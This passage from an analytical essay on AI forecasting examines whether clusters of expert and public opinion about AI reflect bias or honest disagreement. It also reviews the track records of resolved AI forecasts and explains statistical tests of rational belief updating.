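BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + *p* ln *n*.

The log-likelihood measures fit, *p* is the number of estimated quantities, and *n* is the number of people. A lower BIC is better. The four-class model had 123 estimated quantities, so its penalty was 123 × ln 5,255, or about 1,054. Rafe and colleagues also checked how clearly each model sorted people, on a scale where 1 means no doubt about anyone's class and 0.80 is the usual minimum.

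| Classes | BIC | Improvement from adding the last class | Clarity of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 103,665 | 10,399 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 | 0.789 |

The BIC kept falling with each added class. Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes because the improvements were getting smaller and because the smallest of five classes would have held only 1.5% of people, below their minimum of 5%. That choice is reasonable, but the data didn't require it, since the improvements shrank more sharply after three classes and after six than after four.

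| Class | Share | Typical answer about the six problems |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often little or no concern |

The four classes look more like a single scale of concern cut into four pieces than like the qualitatively different groups Rafe and colleagues take them to be. Latent class analysis produces classes even when opinions vary smoothly, so finding four doesn't show that the public has four separate outlooks.

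The central assumption, that answers are unrelated within a class, also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions that share the same answer options. Some people may simply like to choose the end of a scale. Members of the Extreme Alarm class chose "extremely concerned" 74% to 94% of the time, depending on the problem.

Age, sex, income, party and other background characteristics did little to predict which class a person belonged to. Republicans and Democrats divided into similar classes, so these packages were not party positions. But the more alarmed classes also tended to see speeding, phone use at the wheel and other driving hazards as bigger problems in their communities. Views about biased algorithms have no logical bearing on views about speeding, so this is a package of unrelated beliefs. Rafe and colleagues think it reflects broad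 world views about risk. A general tendency to worry, or to give strong answers, would explain it just as well, and neither involves group loyalty.

The classes depend on the questions asked. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect profits, prices, wages and jobs. They also chose four classes: people who mostly expected AI to replace workers' skills (37.5%), to add to them (33.5%) or to make little difference (12%), and people who didn't know (17%). Compared with people who expected AI to add to workers' skills, those who expected replacement were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States, but for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. So neither a left-wing nor a right-wing outlook seems to imply these beliefs about AI.

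Nobody could usefully repeat this analysis on Field's experts, because two classes and nine five-point questions would mean estimating 73 quantities from 111 people.

### One honest disagreement

Clusters of opinion can form without any loyalty to a group if people disagree about one important question and reason sensibly from their answers. Suppose 1,000 experts judge each of three statements on its merits: that AI systems would resist being switched off, that the risk of catastrophe is serious, and that companies should build AGI slowly. Half the experts believe advanced AI will have goals of its own, which makes them 80% likely to agree with each statement. The other half are 20% likely to agree with each.

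Suppose instead that none of them has thought about goals. Half belong to a cautious community and half to an enthusiastic one, and on each statement, each member has an 80% chance of giving their community's usual answer out of loyalty.

| Statements agreed with | Unrelated opinions | One honest disagreement | Group loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 125 | 260 | 260 |
| Two | 375 | 240 | 240 |
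| One | 375 | 240 | 240 |
| None | 125 | 260 | 260 |

Honest disagreement and loyalty produce exactly the same answers, so no statistical method could distinguish the two explanations using these answers alone. In both cases, every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.36, well above Field's threshold, and latent class analysis would find two equal classes.

Asking people directly about AI's goals might help distinguish the two explanations. If beliefs about those goals explain the cluster, the answers have a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other statements, and the partial correlations between those statements, controlling for the answers, are zero. If the answers are just another sign of loyalty, their correlation with each statement is only 0.36, and the partial correlations are about 0.26. But this test requires a very good question. If answers to a vague question match people's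 real views of AI's goals only 80% of the time, their correlation with the other statements drops from 0.6 to 0.36, and the two explanations again predict identical answers.

Honest disagreement about goals could well explain Field's clusters. Two of the five statements in the network are about goals and drives, and a person's view of the other three should depend partly on their view of those two.

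People who honestly hold a cluster of opinions can still be biased. If advanced AI turns out to have no goals of its own, everyone who reasoned from the belief that it would have them will have made several related errors. A group's agreement on all three statements is therefore not three separate pieces of evidence that the group is right.

### Influence and selection

Opinions can cluster because they share a common cause, such as a belief about goals or membership of a community. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, describe two other mechanisms. Beliefs can affect one another, as when someone who thinks the risk is overstated stops reading about it and never meets the arguments about off switches. The way people enter the sample can also create a correlation that doesn't exist outside it. Kruis and Maris prove that standard models of all three mechanisms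 are mathematically equivalent for yes-or-no answers, so a good fit to the data can't show which mechanism produced the cluster. Researchers often choose a model according to the tradition they work in. According to *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026), models with hidden variables usually imply a common cause, while network models represent the answers as affecting one another.

When few people answer a survey, differences in who replies could considerably distort the correlation between beliefs. Suppose a survey goes to 2,000 people and asks about two unrelated beliefs, with 500 people holding both, 500 holding neither, and 500 holding each one alone. People who hold both or neither have a clear position, and 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of those who hold only one. The overall response rate is 10%, as in Field's survey, and the replies show a correlation of 0.5 between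 the beliefs. The correlation would still be 0.25 if people with a clear position were only 1.7 times as likely to reply as the rest.

Trust can also tie unrelated beliefs together, even among people who only want the truth. In Weatherall and O'Connor's computer simulations, agents investigate two unrelated questions and share their evidence with everyone, but give less credit to evidence from agents who disagree with them. The probability an agent gives to the reported evidence being real is

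1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *p*), or zero if this is negative,

where *p* is how likely the agent already considered that evidence, *d* is the distance between the two agents' beliefs on both questions together, and *m* is the strength of mistrust.

Suppose *p* is 75%. An agent fully accepts a report from someone with identical beliefs. If the agent and the source agree about the second question but are certain of opposite answers to the first, *d* is 1. With *m* = 1, the probability stays at 75%, so the report has no effect, even if it concerns the question they agree about. With *m* = 2, the probability falls to 50%, and the agent moves away from what the evidence supports.

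In one set of simulations, half of the agents began certain that one answer to the first question was right, and the other half certain that it was wrong. When the agents then disagreed on the second question, they tended to split into the same two groups, more than when trust was set separately for each question. Stronger mistrust generally left fewer agents with the right answer. The simulations show that this can happen but don't test whether it happens among AI experts. It would happen if sceptics ignored safety researchers' data on AI progress because the two groups disagreed about extinction, or if safety researchers did the same to sceptics.

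### Data that would separate the explanations

Survey organisers could add questions that have no logical link to whether AI will have goals, such as which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right or whether cities should allow more housing. If the clusters come from one honest disagreement about goals, the answers should not correlate with opinions about AI. If each community also has a usual answer to these questions, and members give it as often as in the example, the correlation would again be 0.36. A survey of about 60 people could detect that, but detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take nearly 800.

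The extra questions shouldn't be about danger, because the driving results show that people who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. Field's statement about moral concern for AIs is the closest existing example. Its low correlation with the other statements is mild evidence against group loyalty, but it is only one statement. A high correlation wouldn't prove loyalty either, since people with a similar education or temperament may choose the same field.

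Following the same people for several years would show which opinions change first. If beliefs about goals drive the other opinions, those opinions should change after the beliefs do, whether or not the person has changed employer or social circle. If the community drives them, opinions should change after someone joins a new employer or social circle, even on unrelated questions. LEAP already surveys the same panellists repeatedly and could add a question about when they changed jobs.

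People often move because their views are already changing, so they need to be compared with similar people who didn't move. A fellowship in AI safety could survey all its applicants, then compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. The fellows would also learn about AI, so new evidence could explain a change in their views on extinction, though it would be harder for it to explain a change in their views on housing.

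Surveys could also record who respondents know. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) found more than 14,000 statistically significant correlations involving Americans' lifestyles, such as liberals being more likely to read horoscopes. Much of the link between lifestyle and politics remained after accounting for demographic background. In their simulation, agents who preferred others like themselves and copied their neighbours ended up with correlated opinions that had no intrinsic connection. But ordinary surveys can't be used to test this explanation, because they almost never record information about respondents' friends and colleagues.

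Clarke surveyed people about whom they defer to, which is one kind of social tie. Researchers running a fuller survey could ask AI experts to name the five people they discuss AI with most, and then invite those people to take it too. If one honest disagreement about AI's goals explains the clusters, experts who agree on that question should be equally similar on other questions whether or not they know each other. If those who know each other are more similar, social ties probably matter too.

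Experts who share their friends' opinions may have become friends because they already agreed. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that separating people's choice of similar friends from their friends' influence on them requires strong assumptions when researchers have only observational data. A fellowship could avoid the problem by randomly assigning its members to discussion groups and asking for their opinions before and after. If opinions converged more within groups than between them, the members' choice of company could not be the reason.

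## Track records: what resolved forecasts show

We can tell which forecasters were right only once a question resolves, meaning that its outcome is clear. Enough short-range questions about AI have now resolved to show that most groups expected slower progress than occurred. But these questions depend on one another, so they are weaker evidence about the forecasters than the same number of independent questions would be.

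### The first XPT results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that came about:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
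| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

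In all six cases, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. So the experts may have forecast AI better because they knew more about it, or because specialists generally expect technology to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

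Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the Olympiad, so a good average score over a mixed set of questions can hide a poor record on AI.

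The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This undermines the argument that we should trust the superforecasters' low risk estimates because superforecasters are more accurate. It also undermines the argument for trusting the experts' high estimates because the experts were less surprised by AI.

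The check could still have missed a moderate relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which weakens the observed correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13 (0.25 × √0.25), below that threshold.

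### AI researchers' forecasts

The 2016 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. Because the survey asked what a well-resourced laboratory could do within a year, Levermore used the probabilities for the first five and a half years:

| Probability researchers had given | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
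|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be done, and judged that ten were. To check whether the predicted dates were systematically too early or too late, Levermore also multiplied or divided every predicted waiting time by the same factor and recalculated the Brier score. If the dates were systematically too late, shortening all the waits should have improved the score.

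| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

The original forecasts did best, so there was no clear lean in either direction. The score of 0.21 is unimpressive in itself, since giving every task a 31% chance (the share that came true) would have scored about the same. Levermore's method probably slightly understates the researchers' accuracy, because it rounds most forecasts down to the nearest probability they had stated. Some outcomes were also a matter of judgement.

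The researchers' forecasts about mathematics were much less accurate. In 2016 their median forecast was 35 years until AI would win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 50 years until it would generate and prove theorems good enough for top journals. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers in the December 2024 ESPAI gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

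Other groups expected this sooner than the researchers did, but still too late. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) answered a similar question about a year before the solution. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. An early solution is consistent with that forecast, but spreading the 60% evenly over the period would put only about 4% on the first year.

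As late as June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had contributed, and the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it is weak evidence about the platform's forecasts of AI in general. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

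### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and has since compared a range of forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming tasks) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
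| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist was even further off. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

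Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a comparison that finds almost everyone too cautious suits Todd's view. Todd also chose which forecasts to include. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in its own panel. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 14% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

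That jump is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Luck could explain some of the surprise on this benchmark, but it can hardly explain similar surprises on so many others.

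Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. If a score doubles each period, 2% becomes 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. Someone who saw the first rise of two points and expected two more each period would forecast only 12% at the end. Anyone else who read the charts this way would also have forecast too low, even without a motive to do so or a leader to copy.

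Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment yet. Todd, for example, had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Someone who predicted the benchmark scores correctly but inferred mass unemployment from them alone would have been wrong about employment.

### Forecasters who expect AGI soon

Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had short timelines and high estimates of risk. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If fear or loyalty had generally inflated their expectations, their forecasts for 2025 should have been consistently too high.

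| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
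| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Some of the forecasts were too high and others too low. Many forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on the benchmarks about 80% of those ranges did. On revenue, the forecasters were overconfident and their forecasts were far too low.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had predicted the same growth from $6.4 billion, their forecast would have been about $22 billion, still well below the actual result.

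The respondents also underestimated one of the dangers. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

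One safety researcher, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, answered the same survey in December 2024. Their forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

*AI 2027* described faster progress than almost any other forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by comparing how long each change had taken with how long the scenario had allowed. A pace of 65% means that the world took ten months to make the progress the scenario expected in six and a half. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

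The overall grade depends on how the individual grades are combined. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, averaging over single predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The grade for METR's time horizon was 66% against the forecasters' published curve, which contained an error, and 104% against a curve from their model without the error. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%. By then the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

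These grades come from the forecasters themselves, who have a reputation to protect. But the scenario makes it look as if they expected faster progress than they did. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace could therefore be close to what they expected on average.

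They have since underestimated progress as well. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to predict events too early, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

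That error is small in months but possibly large in proportion, because 18 months is three times as long as six. If a leader's forecasts are always up to a year too early, AGI "in three years" means three to four years. If the true wait is up to three times as long as the leader says, it could mean nine years. Short-range forecasts can't show which rule applies at longer range.

A stricter method makes the leaders look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had settled by September 2026. The only success was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders:

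- Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The website is anonymous and picks "the loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as slightly early. Both methods still suggest that the leaders' predicted dates tend to be too early.

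Prominent sceptics have made errors in the other direction. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked the forecasts of a critic of the AI industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron was forecasting company finances rather than AI capabilities, and Luu chose him because he is widely cited, so this isn't a fair sample of sceptics. Luu had earlier found that well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, were also mostly wrong.

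### Why many results count as few

The results in these tables are not independent tests of the forecasters, because a better AI model tends to raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, and it also brings in revenue. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

How strongly the four XPT results suggest bias depends on whether the questions were independent. Each percentage can be read as the probability a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For well-calibrated forecasters, these percentages should average 50% over many independent questions, because the result is equally likely to fall at any percentile of their forecast. The superforecasters averaged 9.7%. An average that low would arise by luck about once in 1,000 times if the four questions were independent,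 but about once in ten times if all four depended entirely on how fast AI progressed in those years.

For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chances are about one in 25 at one extreme and one in four at the other. The truth is somewhere in between, so the evidence of a lean is moderate for superforecasters and weak for experts. Adding LEAP and ESPAI strengthens the evidence, but those surveys mostly cover the same burst of progress.

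One fast period can also make a permanent optimist look skilled. Suppose fast and slow periods of AI progress are equally common, and a typical benchmark target has an 80% chance of being met in a fast period and 20% in a slow one. An optimist always forecasts 80%, a sceptic always forecasts 20%, and a third forecaster, who can't tell which period is coming, forecasts 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score in a fast period | Brier score in a slow period | Average |
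|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sceptic | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

After a period of fast progress, the optimist has easily the best record, even though the optimist knows no more than the sceptic and the undecided forecaster is more accurate in the long run. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten would only make the optimist's lead look more secure.

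A correct forecast of fast progress can be slight evidence against a forecaster's skill. A skilled forecaster might recognise a coming fast period three times out of four, while someone who always predicts fast progress will get every such period right. To tell them apart, we need a slow period, or separate questions where progress turned out to be fast on some and slow on others.

The 2025 survey had a few such questions, so its mixed results are more informative than another run of high benchmark scores would be. But its median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined forecasts made before the release of OpenAI's o3 model, which were about 30% below the eventual score, with later ones that were about 10% above it.

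The choice of questions also favours forecasters who expect rapid progress. Survey organisers usually pick benchmarks that AI companies are competing on and that still leave room for improvement. Companies then focus on those benchmarks, and a record score can only rise. The forecasters' advantage on such questions may not extend to the rest of the economy. The technologies in the XPT's climate questions, by contrast, hardly advanced.

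Questions that ask when something will happen can also make forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress, because they resolve as soon as the event occurs but stay open if it doesn't. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening within three years. Ten of them happen, and an article about only those ten could truthfully report that forecasters had given each a 10% chance. The Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems attract attention partly because AI succeeded so early. Levermore avoided this bias by checking all 32 tasks on the same date, whether or not AI had done them. Questions about a benchmark's score on a fixed date avoid it too.

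A new check of all the ESPAI tasks, ten years after the 2016 survey, would be more informative than another list of surprises.

### Which suspected biases the record contradicts

AI researchers showed no overall bias in forecasting progress on narrow tasks up to 2023, and they have underestimated it since. This contradicts the suspicion that they generally exaggerate how fast capabilities will improve. Optimists may still be more likely to enter the field, as AI Impacts argued, but if so, something else has outweighed the effect of their optimism on these forecasts.

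It also indicates that outsiders with good general forecasting records can be biased about AI. In the XPT and in Todd's comparison, superforecasters had less at stake than the experts but underestimated progress by more. This fits the suspicion that people who earned their reputations on questions where little changes will expect too little change.

Worried forecasters did not systematically exaggerate near-term capabilities in 2025, but they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. That is an easy mistake for people surrounded by others who share their concern. Company leaders have given dates that were too early, as suspected, though by fewer months than their critics expected.

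These results do not settle whether anyone's estimate of existential catastrophe is biased. A forecaster can be right that AI would master mathematics by 2026 and wrong that it will try to take control, or the reverse. The results also cover only a few years, while most of the disputed forecasts concern much later dates.

### How accuracy declines with distance

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy found that older ones were often too vague to judge or depended on information that is no longer available. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines a set that could be scored. In 1988 and 1997, experts and well-informed generalists gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years, including whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether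 borders would change. The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out that this set allowed a systematic assessment rather than a search for one famously good or bad prediction.

Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock's team argues that these results undercut the common generalisations that specialists struggle to beat generalists and that accuracy always falls over longer periods.

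If the same pattern holds for AI, a short-range advantage for experts would be a reason to trust their long-range forecasts too. The XPT experts had such an advantage on the four AI questions but not across all 38. The four AI results are correlated, so they are weak evidence for trusting anyone's forecast for 2050.

The comparison with AI is also loose, because Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. A single event could also have changed the verdict on who was skilled. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the experts' advantage grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war, it disappeared.

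Two kinds of error barely affect scores on short-range forecasts but become large in long-range ones. The first is misjudging the rate of growth. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete starts at one hour and doubles every four months, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every six. After one year, the true length is eight hours and the forecast is four. After five years, the true length is 32 times the forecast. The forecaster's predicted date is six months late for a level that AI reaches in one year, and five years late for a level it reaches in ten.

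The second error is failing to add up risk over time. If a catastrophe has a probability *f* each year, independently of other years, its probability over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% annual risk compounds to a 63% risk over a century. Tetlock and colleagues warn that some people effectively average the yearly figures and give 1% for the whole century. Someone who makes this mistake will get the same score on next year's forecast as someone who calculates the century's risk correctly.

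More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91), which is almost no evidence.

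## Tests that do not need the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but researchers can already check for some mistakes. A forecaster may change a probability too often, give two probabilities that contradict each other, or badly misjudge what other people think. Tests for these mistakes are much better at finding poor reasoning than at finding a bias that a whole group has shared from the start.

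### Belief movement

People who keep changing their minds ought to be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that needs only the forecaster's own probabilities. It compares two quantities:

- Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time.
- Uncertainty reduction is the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%.

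For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The possible values of *q* must average to *p*, because someone who expects their forecast to be higher on average next month should raise it today. The right-hand side therefore averages zero.

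Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, then 50%, then 80%, and then the event happens. Movement is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.22. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.16 to 0, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.06.

That excess doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted. The table lists everything that could have happened to a perfectly rational forecaster who started at 20% and might have received bad news at any stage:

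| Path | Chance | Movement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 60% | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 20%, 50%, 0% | 15% | 0.34 | +0.18 |
| 20%, 50%, 80%, 0% | 5% | 0.82 | +0.66 |
| 20%, 50%, 80%, 100% | 20% | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0 |

A rational forecaster's excesses and shortfalls in movement average out to zero, but any single path can have either, so one path is evidence of a problem only if it is extreme. By a formula in Augenblick and Rabin's more detailed 2019 draft of the paper, a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2, which would take seven swings between 20% and 80%. Too little movement on one question never proves a problem, because a long series of tiny changes is sometimes correct.

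The equality holds over any period, so the test works on questions that are still open. Suppose someone's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rises from 10% to 20% and falls back twice over four years. Movement is 0.04, and uncertainty hasn't fallen. If a forecaster did this on dozens of unrelated questions, we could conclude that they overreact to news. A hundred people doing it on the same question would be much weaker evidence, since they would all be reacting to the same events.

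*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies similar reasoning to p(doom). A forecast that starts at 20% and moves only one point at a time needs 1,600 changes on average before it resolves, or about 22 a year until 2100. A commenter objected to the assumption that beliefs move in small random steps. A few large shocks could produce the same movement, so someone who hasn't changed their p(doom) for a year isn't necessarily ignoring evidence.

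The test can miss a badly wrong starting forecast, because it detects only a tendency to drift back toward 50% or away from it. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who updated perfectly but started at 60% when the evidence justified 50%. These forecasters failed the test 5–6% of the time, about as often as fully rational ones. A group that chose the wrong reference class years ago but has updated sensibly since would probably pass.

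A series of predicted years isn't enough for the test either, because we also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. For dates, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. Moving a date from 2060 to 2040 gives a squared movement of 20² = 400. That is unremarkable if the forecaster began with a standard deviation of 30 years, which is a variance of 900. But if the standard deviation was five years, the variance was 25, and the squared movement is already 16 times the total they should have expected. The Metaculus date for AGI moved almost four decades in about six years, but we can't judge that movement without knowing the forecast's spread.

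### What the test finds in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made about 593,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half as well. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average, so excess movement looks like a lasting habit. Overreacting to news or forgetting older evidence would produce it.

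People may also make both kinds of error. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI might therefore make too much of each new benchmark score and too little of a real breakthrough. The two errors could cancel out in the average, which would then look normal.

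In March 2023 an analyst tried the test on Metaculus, using only the second half of each question's life because early forecasts are less reliable:

| Questions | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (5,335) | 0.0238 | 0.0191 | 1.25 |
| AI (199) | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 1.52 |

The analyst found no grounds for rejecting rational updating, because the *p*-values for individual questions averaged about 0.4. That average is weak evidence about the whole set, because single questions rarely fail this test. The analyst also calculated a ratio for each question and averaged the ratios, which gave −43 for all questions and −3.9 for AI. These figures mean very little, because each ratio divides by the fall in uncertainty, which was close to zero for many questions and so produced absurd results. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging the numerator and denominator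 across questions before dividing, as in the table's last column.

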